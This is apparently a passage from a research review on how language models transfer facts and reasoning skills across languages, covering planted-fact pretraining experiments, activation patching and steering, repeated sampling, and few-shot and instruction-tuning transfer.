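The other two tests showed no effect of script, but that result is uncertain. English is always the source language in these tests, so the same-script group contains all the languages written in Latin letters. For academic concepts, that includes Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu as well as French and German. Some of these languages have little training text, which could hide a benefit from sharing a script.

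Transfer has improved over time. When Bajpai and colleagues split the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025, the median HAT score rose from 91 in the older group to 98 in the newer one for mathematics, from 73 to 88 for academic concepts, and from 65 to 75 for facts. They describe progress on facts as stalled because the difference disappeared when they grouped some newer models with the older ones to fit the data better. But that method uses the results to choose the groups, and splitting by date alone shows a gain of about ten points. The date may not be the cause, since the newer group includes all the Gemini models, which transfer unusually well. The test questions may also have been in the newer models' training data.

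Thinking before answering helped on all three tests, and it helped most with facts. Turning it on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 21 points on ECLeKTic and by about 9 on each of the others, where there was less room to improve. This is a little surprising, because it isn't obvious how reasoning helps a model recall a fact such as the name of a dubbing actor. The models did at least 95% of their thinking in English, whatever the language of the question, but Bajpai and colleagues did not see them translate whole questions into English first. On ECLeKTic, the models thought for 15–19% longer when the questions were in the target languages, and they probably spent some of that extra time working out which person or place the question was about.

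### Separating recall from reasoning

A mathematics problem contains the information needed to solve it, but to answer a factual question, a model must recall information stored in its weights. Most realistic tasks require both reasoning and recall. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* by varying how much a model had to recall. They fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters on English questions and tested them in nine other languages. Their measure was similar to the transfer score but corrected for guessing.

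In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions that depend on several facts. Transfer was better in every language when the prompt supplied the facts. In more detailed tests of one model, LLaMA-2, transfer fell steadily as the prompt supplied fewer of them. The reasoning was the same in each version, so the need to recall facts must have held transfer back.

Hu and colleagues then wrote problems that require no outside knowledge, including arithmetic, swapping and deleting words in a list, and logical deductions about invented things. Transfer from English often exceeded 90% in seven of the nine languages. It was much weaker for LLaMA-2 in Arabic and Hebrew, which the model had seen little of. Versions of the model with extra training in those languages did far better, with transfer above 95% in Hebrew. This suggests that the original model did poorly in those languages because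 it had trouble understanding the questions.

They also found that, in LLaMA-2, versions of a problem in different languages activated more of the same neurons when the task was pure reasoning than when it was recall. They suggest that the model uses one mechanism for reasoning in all languages but stores facts separately for each. The overlap is consistent with that, but it doesn't prove that the shared neurons do the reasoning.

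Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash more and more help with ECLeKTic. They counted a question as a success only if the model answered it correctly in both the source and the target language.

| Help in the prompt | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| Name of the source language | 41.4% |
| Title of the source article as well, in the original language | 47.4% |
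| Text from the source article | 94.3% |

The last result shows that the model could read a passage in one language and answer a question about it in another, so its difficulty was in finding the fact. The two results before it suggest that some of the missing facts were in the model, because the name of a language gives almost no information about the answer. The title gives more information and could help a model guess.

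Other experiments support this. Bandarkar and colleagues found that giving models a question's key names in their original language helped most when the two languages had different scripts. They also trained two models to reason about how a foreign name might be spelled, which narrowed the gap between scripts. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) gives an example of a model answering wrongly when it reasons in English but correctly when it reasons in Japanese. Reasoning in several languages improved knowledge transfer in every model tested.

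### Planting fictional facts

None of these experiments shows how often a model read a given fact in each language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 facts and adding them to the pretraining text. One was that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact, they generated a few hundred short documents per language, styled as advertisements, news items or forum replies. They also generated multiple-choice questions that the model never saw in training.

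They divided the facts into 16 groups. The model read the facts in each group about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in language A and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in language B, with a different combination for each group. After pretraining, they fitted this equation to its accuracy on questions in language A:

accuracy in A = *α* + *β*ₐ × (readings in A) + *β*ᵦ × (readings in B) + error

Here *β*ₐ is the accuracy gained from reading the fact once in the language of the test, and *β*ᵦ is the accuracy gained from reading it once in the other language. Their cross-lingual equivalence score is

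100 × *β*ᵦ / *β*ₐ

averaged over both directions. At 100%, reading a fact in Arabic helps with an English question as much as reading it in English does. At 0%, reading it in Arabic doesn't help at all.

A model with 360 million parameters, pretrained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, scored 0.9%. According to the fitted equation, 1,000 readings in English raised accuracy on English questions by 49 percentage points, while 1,000 in Arabic raised it by 0.3. The score for English and Russian was 1.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model for English and Arabic scored 5.9%, but its size probably wasn't the reason. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, and when Gaber and colleagues fitted a curve of that shape, the small model scored 0.15% and the large one 0.09%.

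To find the cause, they repeated the experiment with two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, as Schäfer and colleagues had done. The score was −2.6%, and −1.5% at 7 billion parameters; negative values here are noise around zero. Separate tokens were enough to stop facts learned in one copy from transferring to the other.

They then connected the copies in several ways. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. When every token and its twin had to share 20% of those numbers, the score was 8.6%, and when they had to share half, it was 82.7%. The score was 78.6% when the twins started training with identical embeddings that could then change freely. It was 59.9% when the copies had only the 2% most frequent tokens in common, which make up half of ordinary text.

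Real languages were much harder to connect. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English counterpart from a dictionary and kept the Arabic word order, so that "The small boy used a dictionary" became "used the boy the small dictionary". This raised the Arabic score from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same method raised the Russian score to 23.3%. Assigning the English words at random gave only 3.0% for Arabic, and spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters gave −0.3%. So the shared tokens had to have similar meanings to raise the score much.

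Gaber and colleagues call separate tokens a root cause of the problem, and their experiments with copies of English support that. But even with almost every Arabic word written as an English one, reading a fact in one language was worth only about an eighth as much as reading it in the other. Differences in grammar and flaws in the dictionary may explain some of the remaining gap. The invented names probably also hindered transfer, because few would be in the dictionary and their letter-by-letter spellings might not match the English ones. The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because each comes from a single training run and the curved formula reduces 12.6% to 0.49%, although it ranks the main conditions in much the same order.

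### When models keep languages apart

Separate tokens don't always prevent transfer. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 2 million parameters on facts about where and when imaginary people were born and died. Their two "languages" were sets of sentence templates that shared no words except the names, places and dates. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had read them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the data.

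Early in training, each model either formed similar representations of the same fact in both languages or grouped its representations by language. Only the first type could later recall facts across languages. The measured similarity of the representations had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages.

Blum and colleagues argue that a model separates two languages when the language is useful to know and easy to recognize. For example, if Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often, knowing that a text is in Spanish helps the model guess a person's birthplace before it has learned anything about them. They tested this by adding new facts to even out how often each answer occurred in each language. Recall across languages improved, even though the number of facts appearing in both languages did not increase. Recall got worse when they used the same number of new facts to make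 the imbalance larger.

The researchers had models read one character at a time to change how easy the languages were to recognize. Transfer was better when both languages used lowercase letters than when one was in capitals. A distinctive script such as Greek should reduce transfer in the same way, which fits the ECLeKTic results. Using ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not improve transfer.

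This theory might also explain part of the difference between facts and reasoning, although Blum and colleagues tested only simple recall. Knowing that a text is in Spanish helps to predict where someone was born, but it doesn't help to predict the sum of 22 and 23. A model would then be less likely to learn arithmetic separately for each language. Another, simpler explanation is that one method of addition works for every sum, so a model that has connected Arabic number words to that method can do them all. But knowing where one person was born doesn't help to predict where the next was born, so each name needs its own connection.

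### Why the two measures differ so much

Most of the models that Bajpai and colleagues tested had HAT scores between 55 and 85 on ECLeKTic, and the average was above 60 even across scripts. In the planted-fact experiments, the ordinary English–Arabic and English–Russian models scored between 1% and 6%. These results are compatible because the scores measure different things.

Suppose a model has read a fact 1,000 times in German and 100 times in English, and answers correctly every time in German and 80% of the time in English. The HAT score counts the correct English answers as successful transfer, even if the model learned the fact entirely from the 100 English readings. The equivalence score counts those readings toward English. In Gaber and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose fastest over the first 300 readings, so a fact that is rare in a language may still appear often enough to be learned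 in it. A topic without its own English Wikipedia article may well appear elsewhere in English.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured how much this matters for real facts. They took a small model pretrained on English, continued its training on Persian text and tested it on 500 facts, with five possible answers to each question. Of the facts it knew in English, it got 59.7% right in Persian. Another copy, trained without any of the Persian sentences that mentioned the subjects of those facts, got 39.9%. The original model, with no Persian training, got 27.5%. So about three fifths of the apparent transfer above that baseline depended on the removed sentences. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference.

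Some correct answers are also guesses. When Oji and colleagues replaced their carefully chosen wrong answers with random ones, the score of the model trained on all the Persian text rose from 59.7% to 70.7%. A Persian name listed with four unrelated countries is easy to guess. ECLeKTic has no answer options, but one of its questions asks which country AFN Bremerhaven was in, and anyone who has heard of Bremerhaven could guess Germany.

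Real facts also have advantages that the planted ones lacked. Many concern well-known subjects. Oji and colleagues found that facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text barely transferred, while the model got about half right for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions. Gaber and colleagues invented names that shared no tokens across scripts and let no document appear in both languages. Ordinary web text includes translations and pages that give a name in two scripts, which could help a model link the two forms. Commercial models are also larger, have further training after pretraining and can think before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21 points lower on the same questions with thinking turned off.

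No experiment has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes to a large commercial model's HAT score. The Persian results suggest that direct reading could account for a large part of the score, but they come from a model with only 572 million parameters.

### Missing facts and missing skills

For reasoning, the evidence here supports the third step of the argument about capability tests, which was that a model that succeeds after a few examples must already have had the skill. A model that can do logical deductions in English but fails at them in Hebrew probably has the procedure but lacks enough Hebrew to apply it. The strongest models may have little hidden ability left to reveal, at least in school mathematics, where the HAT score is close to 100.

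With facts, by contrast, a few examples about other people can't teach the model where someone was born. If the model can name that person's birthplace only after seeing such examples, and guessing is unlikely, the fact was latent. But the examples may well fail to bring it out, because thirty Arabic questions and answers about other people wouldn't link an unfamiliar Arabic spelling to the English name under which the model learned the fact.

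A model that starts to answer factual questions after training on a large amount of Persian text may have learned the answers from that text. An evaluator who took a high HAT score as proof that the model already knew them could wrongly credit it with hidden knowledge. An evaluator could also miss knowledge that a model does have. A model with planted facts would fail an Arabic question about Arqous but pass the same question in English, so the fact is in its weights. Asking in the language where the fact is most common is therefore a better check than adding more examples in Arabic.

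Many of the skills that evaluators care about combine recall and reasoning. Finding a flaw in industrial control software, for example, requires knowing how that particular system works as well as how to reason about it. If a model fails at this task, a few examples might show it how to apply reasoning it already has, but they won't supply details of the system that it never learned.

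## When a model fails in one language, does it lack the skill or fail to use it?

A model that answers a question correctly in English and wrongly in Italian may have misunderstood the Italian. It may also have worked out the answer but failed to put it into Italian, or its answers may vary between the right one and several wrong ones. A single test score doesn't distinguish these cases. Some researchers try to tell them apart by examining the numbers inside the model as it processes the question, and others by asking the same question many times.

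### What happens between question and answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then combines a token's list with those of the tokens before it and adds the result to the token's list. Researchers call these lists activations or representations. By a middle layer, such as layer 14 of 32, the list for the last token of a question can reflect the whole question. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final token of the prompt to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

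To compare a sentence with its translation, researchers run both through the model and take the last token's activations at the same layer. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In many models almost any two vectors are similar, so a high value means little unless it is higher than the value for unrelated sentences.

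In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compared how LLaMA-2 and a small model called BLOOM represent factual questions, such as one about the capital of Canada, in English and in translation. The similarity between the two versions rose to about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell in the last few. When the two questions asked about different countries, similarity started to fall much earlier, at around layer 12 in LLaMA-2. So the match in the middle layers depended on the particular fact as well as the type of question.

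Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which calculates token probabilities from an earlier layer as if it were the last. When they asked LLaMA-2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" appeared in English in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Up to about layer 28, the correct answer typically rose in the model's ranking in both English and the language of the question. After that, it kept rising only in the language of the question. They traced many failures to this late switch of language, and a shortcut that bypassed the final layers made the models more accurate.

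In such cases, the model had retrieved the fact but failed to output it. But capitals of countries appear in training text in almost every language, so the result may not hold for obscure facts, which models may store separately by language.

### Replacing Italian activations with English ones

The logit lens gives a reading of a layer, but doesn't show whether the later layers use what it finds. Activation patching tests this by changing the activations. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on Belebele, a set of 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages, which human translators have put into 122 languages. The model got 80.3% right in English, 69.3% in Italian and 55.4% in both Hindi and Thai. It answered 148 questions correctly in English but not in Italian. For each of these, the researchers took four steps:

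1. Run the English question through the model and save the activations of one token near the end of the prompt, at one layer.
2. Run the Italian question through the model up to the same layer.
3. Replace the activations of the corresponding Italian token with the saved English ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether the answer has changed.

They repeated this at every layer. Replacing the activations of the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 102 of the 148 failures (68.9%). Replacing them in the early or late layers had little effect. By the late layers, the answer was already determined and the second-to-last token no longer influenced it much.

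Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from poor representations in the middle layers, whereas Wang and colleagues blame the final layers. The tasks may explain the disagreement. In the Belebele tests, the model answered with a letter from A to D, the same in both languages, so it couldn't fail by choosing the wrong Italian word.

If poor middle-layer representations cause the failures, those representations should be less similar to the English ones when the model fails. The researchers tested this with tasks such as choosing the ending of a story. In one of their three measures, a question counted as well aligned if the story with each ending was closer to its own translation than to the translation with the other ending. In 30 of 33 comparisons across several languages, tasks and measures, alignment was higher for questions the model got right in both languages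 than for those it got right only in English. However, only eight of the differences were statistically significant, and the largest was about 14 percentage points. The similarity of two representations is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will get a particular question right.

### Does the patch supply the answer?

Greenblatt and colleagues don't count a prompt that supplies the skill, and the same objection applies to patching. By layer 14, the model may already have computed B as the answer to the English question, and the patch may simply copy that answer into the Italian run. Something like this certainly happens at the last layer, where replacing the final token's activations corrects nearly all the failures because the model then outputs its English answer.

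To test whether the answer letter alone explained the corrections, Ravisankar and colleagues patched in activations from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. If it did, this patch would work as well as one from the matching English question. At layer 14, however, 61 of the 148 failures (41.2%) changed to the correct answer only with the matching patch. The letter alone could explain the other 41 corrections. In French, the model was also more certain of its corrected answers after a matching patch than after an unrelated one.

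The control rules out the answer's letter as the explanation for those 61 corrections, but not the answer's content. For example, one Belebele passage is about fencing, and the correct answer to its question is that people usually fence "in a duel format". The English activations might already contain the idea of a duel, in which case the model would only need to find the Italian option that mentions one. A patch from an unrelated question wouldn't contain that idea, so it would fail to correct the answer even if the matching patch had worked by giving the answer away.

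This possibility is serious because Ravisankar and colleagues note that models can encode the text of the chosen option, its letter or both, depending on the layer. They also call for more work to separate shared meaning from the production of the answer. One test would be to insert activations only from the English passage, which comes before the question in the prompt. Llama processes text from left to right, so those activations can't contain the answer to a question it hasn't processed yet. Matching the tokens would be difficult, though, because the two passages differ in length and word order.

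Even if the patch supplies only the meaning of the question, someone has to translate the question into English first. The English score already showed that the model can answer questions about a passage. Patching also shows that the model can finish the task in an Italian run once it has a good representation of the question. We still don't know whether it could form that representation from the Italian text if given a better prompt or a few examples.

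### Steering toward English

Steering is less open to this objection because it makes the same change to the activations for every question. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, took 50 questions in English and in another language, *m*, and calculated a steering vector:

*v* = average of [*h*(question in English) − *h*(same question in *m*)]

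Here *h* is the list of activations for the last token of the prompt at a chosen layer. When the model answered a new question in language *m*, they added *γv* to its activations at that layer. A positive *γ* pushes the model's processing toward English, and a negative *γ* pushes it away.

The calculation uses no correct answers, and none of the 50 questions appear in the test. The vector therefore can't contain the answer to a test question, although a patch might.

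Lim and colleagues tried this because of what they had seen with the logit lens. They studied three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They tested the models on Belebele, on academic questions in 15 languages, and on choosing the most sensible continuation of a text in 10 languages. At every fourth layer, they compared the probabilities of the answer options in the prompt's language with those of their English translations. In the middle layers, the smaller models mostly favoured English. The largest ones moved toward the prompt's language, from layer 22 onwards in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

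Models tended to do worse in languages where they favoured English less. On the continuation task, the correlation between favouring the prompt's language and accuracy was about −0.9 in all three Qwen models. On Belebele, the correlation between favouring the prompt's language and how many correct answers carried over from other languages was −0.5 for the smallest Qwen model but zero for the largest. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models have enough capacity to store and retrieve information separately in each language, so they depend less on shared representations.

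Steering helped the small models. The Gemma model with 2 billion parameters became more accurate as *γ* increased, with the best results between 2 and 3, and more of its correct English answers carried over to other languages. Negative values made its accuracy clearly worse. The vectors worked best in the middle layers. On Belebele, the largest gains were in Latin-script languages in which the model had been weak. The smallest Qwen model had room to improve, averaging only 51.7% across the Belebele languages. Lim and colleagues show the sizes of the gains only in charts.

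The gains were smaller on academic questions, perhaps because one vector had to serve many subjects. They were also smaller in the larger models. In the largest Qwen model, steering could make answers more consistent with its English ones but less accurate. Large models may have less hidden ability to bring out, or adding one fixed vector may be too crude for them. Lim and colleagues consider both explanations.

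A steering vector might also work without improving the model's understanding of the language, for example by correcting a tendency to choose option A too often in Yoruba.

Other steering experiments suggest that languages share representations that affect the output. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) used the difference between a model's activations for words such as "Good" and "Bad" to change the sentiment of text. English words worked on Spanish and Chinese text, sometimes better than words from the text's own language. *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* applied steering built from English syllogisms to other languages and reported gains in formal reasoning accuracy of up to 36%. The steering targeted models' tendency to let the meaning of a statement interfere with their logic. That weakness is not specific to any language, so the gains don't measure how much skill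 a change of language had hidden. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to manipulate language-specific neurons had mixed results.

### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling requires no access to a model's activations, so researchers can use it on commercial models. It can also distinguish questions a model sometimes gets wrong from those it always gets wrong, which an average score can't. Say a model always answers ten questions correctly in German and averages 80% on them in Japanese. It might get each question right on eight tries out of ten, or it might always get eight questions right and never the other two. The HAT score would be the same. But taking the model's most common answer to each question would probably get all ten right in the first case, and still only eight in the second.

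Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that most of the gap in recalling knowledge is of the recoverable kind. In their account, a model gives each possible answer *i* a score *zᵢ* and chooses it with a probability proportional to

e^(*αzᵢ*)

The larger *α* is, the more often the model gives its most probable answer. If a change of language only lowers *α*, the most probable answer stays the same but the model gives it less often. If the model doesn't recognize a name or can't retrieve the fact in that language, a different answer is likely to become the most probable.

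For example, a question might have ten possible answers, with a 90% chance of the right one in the source language and about 1.1% for each of the others. The right answer is then 81 times as likely as any other. Halving *α* reduces this ratio to its square root, 9, so the probabilities in the target language become 50% for the right answer and about 5.6% for each wrong one. A test based on one sample would record a failure half the time, but the most common answer among ten samples would nearly always be right.

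The same reasoning predicts a small gap where the model is very confident in the source language. Piratla and colleagues found this on both of their tests: the ECLeKTic test of facts, and a set of academic questions with answer options in a mixture of five European languages. They collected ten answers per question in each language from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and DeepSeek-R1. As they combined more answers, the source and target responses became more alike. They estimate that in about 90% of the ECLeKTic examples and 95% of those in the other test, the error comes from variability rather than a change in the model's most likely answer.

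The 90% and 95% figures cover all the questions, including those with no gap to begin with, so they aren't the share of failures that voting repairs. Two languages can also agree on a wrong answer. For ECLeKTic, the researchers averaged the responses from all eleven target languages before comparing them with the source, which could hide a consistent error in one language.

The results for dates are easier to interpret because a program can check the answers exactly. About 18% of ECLeKTic questions ask for a year. Accuracy on these questions in the target languages rose as the researchers combined more answers, until the gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models shown. But there were only about 70 such questions, so the test could have missed a modest gap.

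Sampling temperature controls how random a model's answers are. If a model repeats the same wrong answer at zero temperature, an evaluator can't conclude that it would never give the right one. For one question whose answer was 1992, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986 every time at zero temperature, but at the default temperature its answers varied and averaged 1991.7. An average close to the right year doesn't prove that the model knows the answer either, since vague guesses can also centre on it.

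Piratla and colleagues also put the question in the prompt together with five translations and asked for a single answer. On ECLeKTic, this raised accuracy in the target languages for all five models:

| Model | Source, question alone | Target, question alone | Source, with translations | Target, with translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 57.6% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 66.9% | 63.7% |
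| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 65.9% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 51.4% | 42.9% |

The experiment excluded translations in the source language's script to avoid giving away the original question. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't show that the translations helped by making the answers less variable, because a question from the Hindi Wikipedia could still appear in English with a spelling of the key name that the model knows better. Keeping names in the source language closed 60–70% of the gap in Gemini 2.0 models, so names clearly matter. The translations also failed to help between Hebrew and Indonesian, which were chosen to represent languages with less text. For that pair, the share of questions GPT-5 answered correctly in both languages fell from 46.6% to 31.0%.

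Asking the same question repeatedly gives cleaner evidence of a latent capability, because it adds nothing to the prompt. If the most common of ten answers is right and unlikely to be a guess, the model had the knowledge even if its first answer was wrong. But taking the most common answer can't help when the right one almost never appears, the case that would worry an evaluator most. Piratla and colleagues also don't know why answers vary more in the target language, and they limit their conclusions to languages reasonably well represented in the training data.

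### Which internal measures predict transfer

Measuring how much a model's representations overlap across languages might seem a cheaper alternative to testing it in each one. Whether this works depends heavily on the measure. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four measures in 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it zero-shot in up to nine other languages. Then they calculated how well each measure's ranking of the models matched their ranking by average zero-shot accuracy:

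| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO) | How often the activations closest to a token's own come from other languages | 0.90 |
| Average Neuron-Wise Correlation (ANC) | Whether each neuron responds similarly to sentences and their translations | 0.84 |
| GMM dominance | How many tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own | 0.52 |
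| Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) | Whether sentences that are similar in one language are also similar in the other | 0.14 |

Anisotropy, the tendency of activations to point in nearly the same direction whatever the text, distorts the weaker measures. In the layers where these models shared most between languages, two random activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.99. This makes all activations look similar under CKA, which gave all 21 models scores between 0.58 and 0.73.

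GMM dominance can wrongly indicate that a model's languages have merged, because it discards the information that separates them. It first removes the directions in which activations vary least, keeping enough to cover 98% of the variation. In every model with a high score, that left just two dimensions out of a thousand or more. A simple classifier couldn't identify a token's language from those two dimensions, but it was right 96–99% of the time using the discarded ones. The measure also made the opposite mistake with XGLM, a multilingual model, scoring it 0.03, the same as the mostly English model OPT. XGLM averaged 55% accuracy in the transfer tests, compared with 41% for OPT.

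ILO avoids this problem by using all the dimensions. For each token, it counts how many of the five nearest neighbours come from other languages and how many different languages they cover. Its correlation with transfer remained at 0.84 after Holmström and colleagues accounted for model size. It was also the only measure that still predicted transfer when they compared models within the same family. ANC's correlation came mainly from differences between families, which also differ in training data.

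None of this shows that overlap causes transfer. More varied training data could increase both, and in von Rad and colleagues' models, closer representations didn't increase transfer, as measured by loss. Holmström and colleagues tested only ten well-represented languages, and say they don't know whether ILO works for languages with little training text. ILO also gives a score for a whole model or language, so it can't show whether a model that gets a particular question wrong in Amharic has the skill to answer it.

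## How few examples in a new language does it take to bring out a skill?

An evaluator can't tell from internal measures whether a model has a particular skill in Amharic, so they have to try to bring it out. How much help the model needs suggests what it was missing. Researchers have used anywhere from no examples to several thousand.

### No examples

The cheapest help is an instruction to translate the question into English first, or to reason in English whatever the language of the question.

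Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, measured how much the language of the question and the language of the reasoning each matter. They used s1, a group of models that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 on 1,000 English problems, mostly in science and mathematics, with long worked solutions. By default, s1 reasons in English. Yong and colleagues made the version with 14 billion parameters reason in each of 11 languages, using instructions and a few opening words in that language. The test was MGSM, the original version of the school mathematics test MGSMv2. When the question and the reasoning were both in English, the model got 94.4% right. These are its scores when one or both were in another language:

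| Language | Question and reasoning both in this language | Question in this language, reasoning in English | Question in English, reasoning in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 88.0% | 88.4% | 94.8% |
| Japanese | 82.0% | 83.6% | 94.4% |
| Bengali | 79.2% | 86.8% | 93.2% |
| Telugu | 54.4% | 60.0% | 84.0% |
| Swahili | 44.4% | 59.6% | 84.0% |

When the model reasoned in English instead of the question's language, its accuracy rose 15 points in Swahili, 8 in Bengali and 6 in Telugu, but hardly at all in French and Japanese. The question's language mattered far more. The model got 59.6% right when it reasoned in English about Swahili questions, and 84% when it reasoned in Swahili about English questions. So it could reason fairly well in Swahili but mainly had trouble understanding Swahili questions. Some errors may also come from the mistranslations that MGSMv2 corrects.

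A perfect translation of the Swahili questions would raise the score from 59.6% to 94.4%, so a translate-first prompt could add about 35 points at most. It would probably add much less, because a model that misreads a Swahili question will also mistranslate it. Even without such a prompt, s1 already quotes phrases from the question and works out their meaning in English. In the four languages that Yong and colleagues examined, at least 92.5% of the sentences in its reasoning were entirely in English, and most of the others contained such quotations.

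Models also fail to follow instructions about language. When Yong and colleagues used only a prompt instruction to make s1 think in the question's language, about 5% of its reasoning on Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai questions was in that language. The original Qwen model, by contrast, kept replying in the question's language even when the prompt included eight worked solutions in English. An evaluator who asks a model to reason in English should therefore check that it did.

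Letting a model reason before it answers can matter more than the language it reasons in. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested seven models on 100 Belebele reading questions in each of six languages: Amharic, Hebrew, Maltese, Japanese, Korean and French. In the standard version, the model had to give the number of the correct option immediately. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 45.3% this way (guessing would score 25%), and 86.3% when it could write out its reasoning first.

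The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on 4,800 Arabic questions, 800 in each of six dialects, with only the option number as the answer. This raised its average without reasoning to 78.8%, a smaller gain than it got from reasoning. For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning and reasoning helped about equally. GPT-OSS-120B can clearly read French, but it scored 58% in French when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason. The low scores came from how the test required models to answer. Models that started above 80%, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, gained very little from either method.

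Neither method worked as well in Amharic. GPT-OSS-120B reached only 61% with reasoning, and Qwen3-8B stayed at 44% with reasoning and after training. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai, 2025) also found that the benefit of longer reasoning varied greatly between languages. In languages with little training text, the first reasoning steps differed from those in English and varied more between attempts. Light training on first steps from high-resource languages, without labelled answers, improved a 7-billion-parameter model, especially in the languages with little training text.

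### A few dozen examples

An influential early study of small amounts of training data is *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, by Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024). They studied instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to respond to requests as a chatbot does instead of continuing the text. They used a version of PaLM 2, which Google had pretrained on hundreds of languages and released in 2023. The training set had 4,640 English requests, such as how to keep a dog hydrated, each with a good answer. They used Google Translate to translate these into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili, for 12 languages in total.

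Such requests have no single correct answer, so the researchers scored models by comparison. For each language, they tuned a reference model on the whole training set in that language. A larger PaLM 2 model then judged the answers of the tested model and the reference model to 617 new requests. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The tested model won a request if the judge preferred its answer both times, and tied if the judge changed its mind. Its score was

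100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / 617

A score of 50 means the model did as well as one tuned entirely on the target language. The judge agreed with native speakers 75–80% of the time in the four languages tested, a little less often than the speakers agreed with each other.

Tuning on just one language transferred to the others. The model tuned on Hindi had the lowest average, but it still scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages. Tuning on English gave the highest average, and tuning on Italian or Spanish also worked well.

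Shaham and colleagues then replaced about 1% of the English training set with 40 examples spread evenly over the other 11 languages, fewer than four per language. Scores in those languages rose substantially, though the researchers plot the gains without giving exact figures. Every request appeared once in each training set, in one language only. The 40 examples were therefore translations of requests that would otherwise have been in English, so the gains did not come from new kinds of task.

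A second experiment used English and just five other languages: Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. Again, about 1% of non-English data was enough for a clear improvement, and this time scores also rose in the six languages missing from the tuning set. A model can't learn to write Czech from a few Finnish and Swahili examples. More likely, tuning on English alone had made the new behaviour partly specific to English, and a few examples in other languages made it less so.

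The researchers also varied the number of languages from one to six, adding them in three different orders, while keeping the training set the same size. The average score in the languages left out of training rose to almost 50 as they added the second, third and fourth languages, then levelled off. Models can score above 50, so the scoring method didn't cause the plateau. A model tuned on an even mixture of all 12 languages matched or beat the reference models in eight of them, with only a twelfth as many examples in each.

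PaLM 2 was well suited to this experiment. All 12 languages were among the 50 most common in its pretraining text, and even when tuned on a different language, it replied in the language of the request in 239 of the 240 answers that Shaham and colleagues checked. Llama models of that period often switched to English, so they might have needed the few examples to correct that habit as well.

### Why similarity and pretraining share did not predict the gains

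Language similarity helps to predict transfer for parsing and for facts, but Shaham and colleagues found no clear effect on instruction following. They tuned a separate model on each of seven Slavic languages and tested it in the other six. Russian and Serbian both use Cyrillic, but tuning on Croatian or Czech helped more in Russian than tuning on Serbian did. Speakers of Czech and Slovak can largely understand each other, yet tuning on Slovak helped least in Czech. A tuning language's share of PaLM 2's pretraining text was also only weakly correlated with the tuned model's average score in other languages (0.22 across the non-English languages in the main experiment).

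One explanation is that instruction following depends little on the details of a language. In both Finnish and Hindi, the model has to answer the question instead of adding another one, cover what the user asked about, and stop at a sensible point. A parser, however, has to handle Finnish word order, and a model recalling a fact about a person has to link it to the Hindi spelling of the name.

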